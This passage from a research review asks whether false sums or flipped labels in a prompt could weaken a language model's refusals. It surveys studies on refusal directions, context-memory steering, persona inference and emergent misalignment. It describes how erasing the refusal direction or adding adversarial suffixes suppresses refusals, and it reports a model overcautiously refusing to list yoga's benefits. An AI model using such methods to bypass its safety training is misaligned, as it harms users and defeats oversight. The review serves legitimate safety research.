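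The same six heads also take part in other tasks. The team tested sums that are two too high, multiple-choice questions in which every correct letter moves up by one, a cipher that moves each letter two places along the alphabet, and addition in base 8. In each case, disabling the heads sharply lowered accuracy on the altered task and raised it on the ordinary version. Some of the altered behavior survived on the multiple-choice questions and the cipher, so the model must also use other components for those tasks. The team found the same three groups in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, although the consolidation heads were less distinct in Mistral.

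Base 8 is the most informative of these tasks because the correction applies only some of the time. Base 8 has no digits 8 or 9, so 13+35 makes 50 instead of 48, while 60+16 makes 76, as in ordinary arithmetic. The team ran 100 prompts for each type of sum, with 32 examples in each prompt. When no correction was needed, Gemma-2 left the ordinary answer alone 93% of the time. When both digits needed correcting, it corrected both only 16% of the time, and when only the last digit needed correcting, it did so 14% of the time. Gemma-2 could pick up a correction but was poor at learning when to use it. Whether an altered rule spreads also depends on when a model applies it, and here the model erred mostly by applying the rule too rarely.

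*Function Induction and Task Generalization* also suggests, but does not test, that sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, could work in a similar way, with the model inferring a "belief-modifying" function from the conversation. All the tasks tested in the paper shift an answer by a fixed number of steps along a sequence of numbers or letters, and refusing a harmful request and complying with it are not positions on such a sequence.

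### One direction for context versus memory

Function induction explains how the model computes 7, but not why it outputs 7 instead of the stored answer, 6. If a single internal setting controlled how closely a model follows its prompt in general, false sums might raise it, and the model would then be more likely to comply with a harmful request later in the prompt. This would be the simplest way for an altered rule to weaken refusals.

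Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for such a setting in the case of facts. Their prompts stated something false, for example that the capital of France is London, and then asked about it. An instruction told the model either to rely on the statement or to ignore it. They counted a pair of prompts as correct only if the model answered "London" when told to rely on the statement and "Paris" when told to ignore it. After fine-tuning on this task, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got up to 95% of the pairs right.

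The choice of source came before the answer itself. Replacing the attention outputs in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the model from one source to the other, but the answer became likely only after about layer 24. In layer 16, the team then searched for a direction, a fixed pattern across the numbers of the residual stream, that would control the choice. If *h* is the residual stream at the last token and *u* is a direction of length 1, they computed

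$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u + c\,u$$

This replaces the component of *h* along *u* with the value *c*. It is a form of steering, which changes a model's behavior by adjusting its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) along a particular direction. The team set *c* to 6 for context and to −6 for memory.

When the instruction was deleted and only *c* determined the source, the fine-tuned model got 83% of the pairs right. With the same direction, the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had never seen the task, got 73% right, so fine-tuning can't have created the direction. The team found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

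One of the test sets is close to the false sums. One prompt declares that 5=9 and asks for (5+1)/2, which is 3 if the model answers from memory and 5 if it follows the context. Steering worked on this set too, but the models generally did better when the prompt contained the full answer than when it redefined only part of the problem. The prompt also states the change openly, whereas in the false sums a model has to infer the "+1" from examples. Minder and colleagues mention jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's safety training, as a case where a model should rely less on its context. But they leave to future work whether their direction also affects other behavior, such as instruction-following.

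A later attempt to use this direction on a different kind of prior failed. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, studied tasks in which Llama 3 (8B) drifts toward common answers. For example, when asked to count a row of identical letters, it tends to give multiples of ten. Steering toward the context lowered accuracy from 11.5% to 9.5% on counting and from 12.8% to 3.9% on forming acronyms. Adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.2% and 46.3%, so the model was capable of better answers than steering produced.

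The test may not have matched the original setup. Zhang and colleagues list a scaling factor of −1, which would favor memory if they used the same sign convention as Minder and colleagues. But the other values they tried only made accuracy worse. A more likely explanation is that the knob selects between a stored answer and one written in the prompt, and the length of a row of letters isn't written there. An altered rule is an intermediate case, because the examples imply an answer without stating it. Neither study tests the knob on a rule learned from examples.

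### How a claim's authority affects the choice

The wording of a claim also influences whether a model follows the prompt or its stored knowledge. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) gave models false claims about the colors of things. Qwen2.5-7B followed the claim about 90% of the time when the wording was authoritative, such as "The grass is definitely purple", but only 14% of the time when the prompt called the same claim an unverified rumor. Citing evidence or a credible source also had an effect, but changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" made almost no difference.

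The team first found a direction in the model's activations that separates high from low authority. They used prompts with true claims so that the direction could not simply represent a conflict with memory. Adding the direction to the activations made the model follow more claims, which shows that the direction can influence the model but not that the model itself relies on it. To test that, they took each pair of high- and low-authority prompts and swapped their naturally occurring values along the direction at eight layers. The swaps closed 68% of the behavioral gap between the two wordings in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B. Random directions closed almost none of it.

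The direction learned on colors was much less useful for other questions. On questions about what objects are made of, it closed only 9% of the gap, while a direction learned on those questions closed 57%. The team also tested facts about states and facts about countries. A direction learned on one of these sets separated high from low authority almost perfectly in the other, but swapping values along it, one layer at a time, barely changed the answers. A model can evidently represent how authoritative a claim is without using that particular direction to determine its answer.

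This weakens the case that false sums could turn up a single setting that affects every later request. If control over the choice transfers poorly from colors to materials, it would be rash to assume that it transfers from arithmetic to weapons. But the evidence doesn't rule out a shared mechanism. Values from the color prompts closed 68% of the gap on materials when the team inserted them along the direction for materials. Shih and colleagues also point out that different tasks could share a representation that isn't a single direction.

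### Falling back on common words

Models also have a much cruder prior, a tendency to predict words that are common in general. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, traced it to one direction in the final matrix and measured how much each prediction depends on it. In their account, the probability of a token *w* is

$$P(w \mid \text{context}) \propto P_{\text{freq}}(w)^{\lambda}\, L(w)$$

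*P*<sub>freq</sub> is how often the token occurs in a large body of text, and *L* is the support it gets from the context. Word frequency counts in full when λ is 1 and not at all when λ is 0.

Across 200 encyclopedia passages, λ fell as coherent text accumulated. It stayed high when the researchers shuffled the words, so the decline depends on the information in the text rather than its length. When they switched to a different article partway through, λ jumped and then fell again.

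The measure covers only word frequency, so it does not show that informative prompts make models abandon what they know. A model with λ near zero can still answer 6 to "3+3=" from memory. The jump at the change of article is more relevant, because a weapon request after a page of sums is also an abrupt change of subject. At least this one adjustment to the context partly resets when the subject changes, but the study did not examine refusals or altered rules.

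### A gate that opens when labels repeat

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how a model looks up labels in its prompt. Gao and Gao studied three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters without instruction tuning, using prompts that assign made-up labels to short sentences. About 20 attention heads in the middle layers store, at each label, the category of the sentence before it. About 90 heads in the upper layers then compare the new sentence's category with the stored ones and copy the labels whose categories match.

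A gate controls whether this lookup takes place. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so these heads attend to the first token when they find nothing useful elsewhere. Once any label has appeared twice, a signal at the end of the prompt reduces the heads' attention to the first token, and they attend to the labels instead. The models gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per category, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six. When Gao and Gao added the signal to prompts without a repeated label, the lookup began there too.

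The gate depends on repetition, and true labels repeat as often as false ones. So if opening the gate affected refusals, a prompt full of true examples should have the same effect.

Gao and Gao also gave the models flipped labels, which lets them measure the pull of the prompt and the pull of stored word meanings separately. They define the margin as the log-probability of the label that fits the demonstrations minus that of the other label. A margin of 0 is a tie, and a margin of 1 means that the model finds the fitting label about 2.7 times as likely. If *R* is the part of the margin due to the demonstrations and *P* the part due to the meaning of the words, then

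$$\text{margin}_{\text{usual}} = R + P, \qquad \text{margin}_{\text{flipped}} = R - P$$

Running every prompt with both usual and flipped labels gives the two values. They did this for four sizes of Qwen3:

| Qwen3 base model | Demonstrations (*R*) | Word meaning (*P*) | Margin with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 |
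| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 |

As models get larger, their priors and the demonstrations in the prompt both have more influence on the output, but the influence of the demonstrations grows more. This helps explain why Wei and colleagues found that larger models override their priors more readily. Larger models also have attention heads that suppress the influence of word meaning more strongly.

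In the instruction-tuned version of the 4-billion-parameter model, both parts were about two and a half times as large (7.30 and 6.75), so the balance between them hardly changed. Wei and colleagues, however, found that instruction tuning made PaLM rely more on its prior knowledge, so the effect of instruction tuning probably depends on the training data and method.

The two influences take largely separate routes. The lookup heads carry the influence of the demonstrations, while the influence of word meaning depends much more on feed-forward blocks outside the circuit. This fits the results from GPT-J and Gemma-2, where the ordinary answer also remained alongside the altered one. The models in all three studies seem to compute both answers and output the stronger one. However, the newest study covers only two categories, up to twelve examples and models up to 8 billion parameters. It also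 leaves out instruction-following, which is much closer to refusal than labeling sentences is.

### The refusal direction

Researchers have looked for the internal basis of refusals with similar tools. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations just after it had read a request, averaged them over 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, and subtracted one average from the other:

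$$r = \text{mean}(\text{harmful}) - \text{mean}(\text{harmless})$$

This gives one candidate direction for each layer and token position, and the team kept the one that best controlled refusals on a separate set of requests. Erasing this direction from the activations throughout each model made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

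*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) still uses this method, applying it to two 8-billion-parameter models to compare multiple-choice with open-ended questions. But *Minionese* (2026) summarizes two findings from 2025 that correct the idea that refusal is a single direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal even though the model still represents the request as harmful. If altered rules did weaken refusals, they could do so in the same way, without weakening the model's representation of the weapon request as harmful.

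*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares the directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusing harmful requests, declining tasks the model can't perform and declining questions that lack necessary information. The directions were clearly different, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Erasing the safety direction removed most safety refusals, but refusals unrelated to safety still occurred at a rate of 30% to 50%.

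A single direction can be enough to strengthen or weaken a behavior even when the model produces that behavior in a more complicated way. This lesson from Joad and colleagues also applies to the context-memory knob.

### Whether the two mechanisms meet

None of these studies connects the refusal direction to false induction heads, function induction heads or the context-memory knob. A connection is possible, though, because all of these components read from and write to the same residual stream, and later tokens can attend to earlier ones. Whatever the previous-token heads recorded at the false sums is therefore still available when the model reaches the weapon request. Text in a prompt can also suppress the refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues found with adversarial suffixes, which are strings appended to a request to get past a refusal. But attackers find these suffixes by searching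 for text that has this effect, and the false sums were not chosen that way.

The components' positions in the model give a little more information. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 9B, Joad and colleagues read the refusal directions at layer 20, at the token just before the reply. The function induction heads identified in Gemma-2 9B are in layers 24 to 39, too late to change the refusal direction at layer 20 at that token, though they could still affect later layers. In 8-billion-parameter Llama models, by contrast, the knob and one of the settings for steering refusals are both in layer 16. But sharing a layer doesn't show that they are related, because a layer's residual stream contains thousands of numbers, enough for many unrelated directions, and the two results come from different versions of Llama.

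The best argument for a link is that the six heads in Gemma-2 carry altered rules for sums, multiple-choice questions and ciphers, so they might carry one for refusals too. But reusing the same heads makes sense for those tasks because each applies a fixed shift to an ordinary answer, and it doesn't show that the heads also affect refusals. A refusal depends on the content of the request, and a shift learned from sums has no obvious meaning there.

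Researchers could test for such a path with existing tools. They would put the same harmful requests after false sums and after true sums, and measure the refusal direction and the separate harmfulness direction in both cases. If the refusal signal were weaker after the false sums, they could disable the function induction heads and see whether it recovered. A full recovery would mean the weakening depends on the heads that carry "+1". If the signal stayed weak while the sums went back to normal, the cause would have to be something else in the prompt or something else the model had inferred from it.

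## Why one altered rule could change other behavior

False sums in a prompt could change a model's reply to the weapon request by changing its estimate of who is speaking. Models train on text by many authors, and what an author says about one subject often helps predict what they will say about others. A writer who claims that vaccines contain microchips, for example, is more likely than most to make false claims about cell towers. Estimating who is writing therefore helps a model predict the rest of a text, including passages on new subjects. Researchers have not traced a path inside a model from false sums to refusals, and the evidence in this section is indirect because none of the studies measures refusals after harmless altered rules.

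### Estimating who is speaking

Let *h* be a hypothesis about the source of a prompt *x*, such as "a careful encyclopedia" or "a prankster". The probability of a continuation *y* is then an average over all the hypotheses:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_h P(y \mid x, h)\,P(h \mid x), \qquad P(h \mid x) \propto P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

*P*(*h*) is the prior probability of the hypothesis, before the prompt gives any evidence. The likelihood, *P*(*x* | *h*), is how probable the prompt would be if the hypothesis were true. The posterior, *P*(*h* | *x*), is how probable the hypothesis is given the prompt. The second formula is Bayes' rule, in which ∝ means "is proportional to". On this view, a prompt makes some of the sources that the model learned about in training more probable and others less probable, without teaching the model anything new.

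In 2021, Xie and colleagues showed that an ideal predictor trained on a mixture of simple random processes learns from its prompt in this way. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that this result holds only under specific assumptions, such as distinguishable processes, and does not cover arbitrary natural-language prompts.

For chatbots, this source is a character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that pretraining teaches a model to write many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. For each training example with input x and reply y, they ask, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" and expect training to make the Assistant more like that character. This would explain emergent misalignment after training on insecure code, because a person who plants vulnerabilities in someone's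 program is more likely than others to be malicious.

This argument is mainly about training, but the same question applies to answers in a prompt. An assistant that writes 1+1=3 might be playing along with a game or might be careless about the truth, and only carelessness would be a reason to expect its other behavior to change.

### A formula for the tipping point

Bigelow and colleagues turned this view into a formula that predicts how many examples it takes to change a model's behavior. They consider a concept, which can be a persona (a speaker with consistent traits) or a set of swapped labels, and compare it with everything that is not that concept. If *p* is the probability of the concept, its odds are *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*), and

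$$\log o = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

- *N* is the number of demonstrations in the prompt, all of which fit the concept.
- *b* is the log odds of the concept with no demonstrations and no steering. It is negative for a concept that the model starts out treating as unlikely.
- *m* is the strength of steering toward the concept. It can be negative.
- *a* is the change in log odds for each unit of steering.
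- γ sets how much evidence the demonstrations provide.
- α sets how quickly further demonstrations lose value. If α were 0, every demonstration would count equally.

Steering changes the starting odds, and demonstrations add evidence. The discount α follows the approach of *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), and it reflects the power laws that researchers have found in many-shot prompts, which a later section covers. The concept becomes more likely than not when the log odds pass 0, at

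$$N^* = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

An invented case shows how suddenly this can happen. Let *b* = −6, γ = 1, α = 0.5 and *m* = 0, so that the log odds are −6 + √*N*. The probability of the concept is about 0.2% with no demonstrations, 5% after 9, 50% after 36 and 88% after 64. A researcher who stopped at 9 demonstrations would therefore see little sign of the later rise. If steering adds 2 to the log odds, the number of demonstrations needed to reach 50% drops from 36 to 16. If steering subtracts 2, it rises to 64.

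Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B and two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The main tests used five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona came with 1,000 statements, and the model answered "yes" or "no" to whether it would make each one. "Yes" fit the persona for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so a model could not match the persona by always answering "yes". The team varied the number of demonstrations from 0 to 128, combined each number with a range of steering strengths, and averaged the model's answers over 100 random prompts per setting.

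They then fitted *a*, *b*, γ and α separately for each combination of model and persona. On held-out data, the predictions for Llama-3.1-8B correlated with its behavior at 0.98 on average, and the results for the other two models were nearly the same. This is impressive for four parameters fitted to 725 averages, but the formula had already been fitted to the same personas and numbers of demonstrations, and only the steering strengths were new. Many of the settings were also easy to predict because they lay on a plateau where the model nearly always matched the persona. The formula failed under very strong steering, where the answers drifted toward chance.

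Adopting a persona shown directly in the demonstrations counts as override. Spread would require demonstrations of one concept to change behavior related to another. The team also fitted the formula to flipped sentiment labels, but they did so separately and measured only how often the model used those labels. They never tested whether flipped labels made a persona more likely. The formula therefore fits both altered rules and personas, but these experiments don't show any spread from one to the other.

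Researchers could use the same formula to test for spread. They would put *N* flipped labels in a prompt, ask the persona questions, and estimate γ for the labels' effect on the persona. A γ near zero would mean that flipped labels are no evidence for the persona, however many the prompt contains.

### One changed rule or an unreliable speaker

Bigelow and colleagues compare one concept with its opposite, but an altered rule can have more than two explanations. A second invented example has three: an ordinary assistant (prior probability 0.989), an otherwise ordinary assistant that follows one changed rule (0.01), and an unreliable speaker (0.001).

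First, suppose the prompt contains four film reviews with flipped labels. An ordinary assistant would give each flipped label with probability 0.01, and an assistant following the changed rule would give it with probability 0.95. The unreliable speaker labels reviews without reading them, so the probability is 0.5. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood four times gives

$$0.989 \times 0.01^4 \approx 0.00000001, \qquad 0.01 \times 0.95^4 \approx 0.0081, \qquad 0.001 \times 0.5^4 \approx 0.00006$$

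Dividing each result by their sum gives the posteriors. The changed rule is now at 99.2% and the unreliable speaker at only 0.8%.

Now suppose the prompt instead contains four wrong sums with no pattern. Each answer has a likelihood of 0.01 under the ordinary assistant, 0.05 under an assistant with one changed rule, and 0.9 under the unreliable speaker. The second likelihood is low because the changed rule doesn't fit the answers well.

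| Hypothesis | Before the prompt | After four flipped labels | After four patternless wrong sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 98.9% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| One changed rule | 1% | 99.2% | 0.01% |
| Unreliable speaker | 0.1% | 0.8% | 99.99% |

If this is right, consistent reversals should affect a model's other behavior less than patternless errors do. A simple rule explains consistent reversals, so they give little reason to doubt the speaker in general, while patternless errors have no such explanation. A page of sums that are all one too high should therefore be safer than a page with the same number of random wrong answers.

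The prediction applies to refusals only if we also assume that speakers who are unreliable about sums are more willing to help with harmful requests. Suppose the unreliable speaker helps with 30% of such requests and the other two with 1%. The harmful compliance rate would be about 1.2% after the flipped labels and 30% after the patternless sums. But if the unreliable speaker is merely bad at arithmetic and also helps with 1%, the rate stays at 1% in both cases.

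The example also depends on what kind of unreliable speaker it includes. A liar who always gives the opposite answer would flip the labels as consistently as an assistant with a changed rule. If the likelihood for the third hypothesis is 0.95 instead of 0.5, its posterior after four flipped labels is 9%. More flipped labels would not change that, because the liar and the assistant with a changed rule are equally likely to produce them. Tasks with many possible wrong answers separate the hypotheses better, because a liar has little reason to give one particular pattern of wrong answers, such as making every sum exactly one too high.

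The invented numbers in the example are too extreme for at least one real model, GPT-4. In the example, four random false equations make it nearly certain that the speaker is unreliable, so the next answer should be wrong about nine times in ten. In the earlier test with such equations, GPT-4 never gave more than 38 wrong answers in 100. It may start with a much lower probability that the speaker is unreliable, or additional equations may count for much less than the first few. It may also attribute the errors to the user, because false sums are evidence about whoever wrote them, whether that is the user or the assistant in its own earlier turns. GPT-4 occasionally remarked that the equations made no sense, which fits this last explanation.

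### Truthful and untruthful personas

The best-known evidence that models represent such speakers comes from Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They proposed that truthful sources on the internet share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, from which a model learns a truthful persona, and that untruthful sources form a separate one. The persona could then affect how the model answers questions on unrelated subjects.

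In their first experiment, Joshi and colleagues tested Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. They used a simple classifier to predict, from the model's activations before it answered, whether the answer would be true. The classifier's F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) was about 65%, slightly better than guessing. They suggest that the activations carry information about the question's style or its false assumptions.

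Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. Training Alpaca on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions raised its share of true answers on the others from 39% to 74%, and training on untrue answers lowered it to 10%. The questions were factually unrelated, so the model couldn't have learned the test answers from the training ones. Training on ordinary question-and-answer data didn't raise truthfulness at all, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain. On a separate collection of misconceptions, training on untrue answers lowered the share from 54% to 31%, but training on true answers raised it only to 59%, an increase within the margin of error. Part of the gain on TruthfulQA may come from the model learning to answer "no", which is often the right answer there.

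These results come from fine-tuning, so they are only a related case. A small test in the same paper is closer to this report's topic because it used prompts. Twenty demonstrations with true answers made Alpaca substantially more truthful on other questions, but ten did not.

Joshi and colleagues define untruthful text as plausible misinformation and exclude blatant errors. Many people online sincerely repeat myths about vaccines, but hardly anyone sincerely writes that 1+1=3, so there may be no untruthful persona for false sums to evoke. The sums might instead suggest a puzzle, a joke or a lesson about mistakes.

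To find out where such personas come from, the researchers trained small transformers from scratch on equations, each beginning with a token that named its source. Each operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, a symbol's true meaning might be addition, but some sources used it for subtraction. In one version of the data, some sources used the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time, and others did so at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each source was right about a different set of operators, so no group of sources was truthful overall.

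The team then tested how the model completed equations for source-operator pairs it had never seen. When the training data contained truthful and untruthful groups, the model extended a source's habits, truthful or not, to the new operator. Without such groups, there was no clear pattern. The model even gave false answers for the most truthful of the new sources, because the training source most similar to that one was wrong about the operator.

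This experiment complicates the prediction that a consistent reversal will stay local. Subtracting whenever one should add is a consistent rule, but the model generalized from one such rule to others from the same source, because sources in its training data with one false rule usually had several. The prediction should still hold for real text if altered rules appear there mostly in puzzles, games and textbook exercises, whose writers are otherwise reliable. They probably do, but that is a guess about the training data. The small models also had an explicit label for each source, whereas a chatbot has to infer the source from the text.

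Patternless falsehood has a model of its own. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained small transformers on pairs of statements, such as a country's capital followed by a person's nationality. With probability ρ both statements were true. Otherwise, the researchers replaced both answers with random ones. If 𝒜 is the set of possible answers, a model that ignores the first statement can give the second true answer a probability of only

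$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

A model can predict the second answer better by checking the first statement. It can give nearly all its probability to the true answer when the first statement was true, and spread its probability over all the answers otherwise. The gain is largest when ρ is one half, because the first statement then removes the most uncertainty. The transformers learned to separate true statements from false ones, and their predictions of the second answer became less confident after a false first statement.

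In this setting, falsehoods without a pattern lower the model's confidence rather than leading it to a particular false answer. As in the invented example, the effect reaches an unrelated statement. But the effect is weaker than the word "unreliable" suggests, and it is unclear how lower confidence would affect a refusal. The training data contained no falsehoods that follow a rule, so the experiment can't compare the two kinds.

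Ravfogel and colleagues also checked whether false statements cluster in text. In a collection of news articles, annotators labeled as "false" about 2% of the events they were certain about. Two events from the same article were both labeled false about twice as often as expected by chance. This supports the hypothesis only loosely, because the labels show whether an article presents an event as having happened, not whether the article is accurate. An accurate article reporting that nobody resigned and nothing burned down would contain two "false" events.

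### Bayesian averages and the mechanism behind them

A good fit to a Bayesian formula doesn't show that a model weighs hypotheses. Bigelow and colleagues note that their formula fits averages over many prompts better than it fits the raw data. Averaging can produce a smooth curve from abrupt changes in behavior. Suppose a model switches abruptly to a persona in every prompt, but after 20 demonstrations in one and 50 in another. The average over 100 such prompts would rise gradually in an S shape, even though the model never accumulated evidence gradually in any of them.

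The order of the examples is a stricter test. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior for a set of independent examples in any order, but reordering the examples in a prompt often changes a language model's predictions. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They proved that averaging a model's predictions over different orders brings them at least as close to the Bayesian answer as a single order does on average, which is one more reason averages can look more Bayesian than individual runs. But the remaining error was small. After 256 random zeros and ones, the predictions of Qwen2.5-7B were 0.020 bits from the ideal, and those of the 14-billion-parameter version were 0.011 bits away. Both models were closer to Bayesian predictions than to a simple count of past frequencies, especially after few examples.

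*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) used a different test. If a model sees 50 coin flips and then generates more itself, the generated flips contain no new information about the coin, so on average they should not change the model's predictions. Most of the models passed this test on short continuations of coin flips, though GPT-4 often did not. Longer continuations and other kinds of data produced clear failures, and the researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) reached the milder conclusion that models broadly update as Bayes' rule requires, and that most of their errors come from skewed starting probabilities. Together, these results suggest that Bayes' rule is a fair approximation for simple sequences, but they provide little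 evidence about whether models infer something as complex as a speaker's character.

Inferring a traveler's preferences is closer to that problem. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model recommends one of three flights, learns which one the user wanted, and repeats this for five rounds. The user has fixed but hidden preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. Without fine-tuning, Gemma-2 9B agreed with an ideal Bayesian adviser about a third of the time, as expected by chance. It agreed 84% of the time after training on the adviser's recommendations and 69% after training on the user's true choices.

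Tsvilodub and colleagues then looked for the estimated preferences inside the models and could read them from the middle layers. In the model trained on the adviser's recommendations, inserting different preferences partly changed what the model recommended. The internal computation matched Bayes' rule less closely than the answers did.

Gemma-2 9B is also one of the models whose adoption of personas fits Bigelow and colleagues' formula. A close fit on personas evidently doesn't mean that a model can infer any hidden trait from a few examples. However, pretraining text contains far more examples of cynical or dishonest people than numerical tables of flight preferences, so models may be best at inferring what kind of person is speaking.

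### Role-play and instructions

A model might also take on a role for part of a conversation without any lasting change in its estimate of who the assistant is. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found several signs of this in Gemma 3, mostly in the 27-billion-parameter version. They identified one direction in its activations that separates true from false answers and another that separates ethical from unethical ones. After they told the model that it was opposite day and showed it two reversed answers, false answers fell on the "true" side of the first direction and unethical answers on the "ethical" side of the second.

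The instruction asked for the opposite answer to every question, including ethical ones, so reversing the ethical answers was part of the task rather than a sign that an altered rule had spread from facts to ethics. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that the directions partly track which answer the situation calls for.

They therefore looked for a direction that separates true from false answers even on opposite day, and tracked it through longer conversations. In one conversation, the assistant gradually began to describe itself as a god. The direction reversed for questions about that conversation's subject but changed little for basic science questions. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the direction flipped back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Science fiction stories had much less effect, presumably because they were clearly fiction.

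Bigelow and colleagues' formula can't produce such rapid reversals because it only accumulates evidence, but a model that tracks each speaker separately could. The stable science questions matter more for spread, since they show that a dramatic change of role can stay confined to its subject. Smaller models in the same family changed less, which is similar to the effect of size on flipped labels. These results all concern internal representations of yes-or-no answers, so it is unknown whether refusals would have stayed as stable as the science questions.

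An even simpler explanation is that the model is following instructions. It may answer 7 only because the user appears to want the pattern continued, which requires no judgment about anyone's reliability. If so, the altered rule should not change the model's other behavior.

Stating the rule openly could help separate the explanations. Marks and colleagues describe a similar change in training. If the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned, because writing it is then ordinary obedience and not a sign of malice. Similarly, announcing that every sum will be one too high should remove any evidence that the speaker is unreliable, even though the model still answers 7. If refusals weakened only without the announcement, that would favor the explanation that the model infers an unreliable speaker. If they weakened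 equally in both cases, the length of the prompt or the steady run of compliant answers would be a better explanation than the speaker's apparent reliability.

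## Tests of whether false answers in a prompt change unrelated behavior

No published experiment appears to measure refusals after a prompt that contains only flipped labels or false sums. Some experiments put false answers in the prompt but measure how often the model later gives false or misaligned answers, not how often it refuses. Dai and Patel do measure refusals, but their harmless examples contain no altered rule, so the next section covers them. All the evidence in this section is therefore indirect. The closest experiment, from August 2026, found a clear effect in some models and none in others.

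### False answers that lead to more false answers

*Early Results*, posted online, tested GPT-4 with random false equations because its author worried that a small amount of bad behavior might set off a cascade of more. But the test measured only whether the next sum was wrong, and the author stopped before trying other models or other kinds of false statement.

Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, used ordinary questions instead of sums. They turned the TruthfulQA questions about popular misconceptions into choices between a true and a false answer. Each prompt began with ten answered questions, and they varied how many of the answers were true. When most were false, GPT-4 became less consistent on new questions, but its average truthfulness did not change much. Longer runs of false answers made GPT-4 less truthful, while GPT-3.5 and the older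 davinci hardly changed. Ward and colleagues suspect that only GPT-4 was capable enough to learn the pattern, which fits the early results on flipped labels and model size.

The new questions covered other subjects, but GPT-4 was still choosing between true and false answers in the same format, so this result is closer to override than to spread. The paper also tested harmful requests, such as how to falsify a police report, by having the models choose between a harmful answer and a refusal after a prompt with a random mix of both. The mix did not change GPT-4's average choice, whereas davinci tended to copy it. Putting the false TruthfulQA answers before these harmful requests would have come close to a direct test of spread, but the team did not do this.

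More recent models also pick up errors from a prompt. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a problem together with a wrong solution, either as the user's suggestion or as the assistant's own earlier answer. Performance fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. For problems that a model always got right, the team used a random whole number from 0 to 100 as the wrong answer, so the errors didn't have to be plausible. But the wrong answer was always an answer to the problem the model was solving, so the model could repeat it without learning any rule. Nam and colleagues did not test whether such errors affect safety behavior.

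### Eight bad answers and 64 unrelated questions

Afonin and colleagues had already reported that a few narrow bad examples in a prompt can make a model's answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Such prompts present the bad answers as the assistant's earlier replies and end where its next reply would begin. The model therefore reads harmful text and is also prompted to continue it. Liu and colleagues set out to separate these two influences.

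The researchers put eight pieces of bad advice, on either investing or extreme sports, into a prompt in two ways. The demonstration version showed each user question with its bad answer as a worked example. The document version presented the same answers word for word as excerpts to consult, without the questions. Each prompt ended with one of 64 new questions, some about the model's values or wishes and others about quick money, physical risks or medical safety.

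A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged the answers. It gave each answer *y* an alignment score *a*(*y*) and a coherence score *h*(*y*), both from 0 to 100, and the answer counted as misaligned if

$$h(y) \ge 50 \quad\text{and}\quad a(y) < 30$$

The first condition keeps confused answers from counting as misaligned. Liu and colleagues still included incoherent answers in the total, so a prompt that only confused the model would get a low misalignment score.

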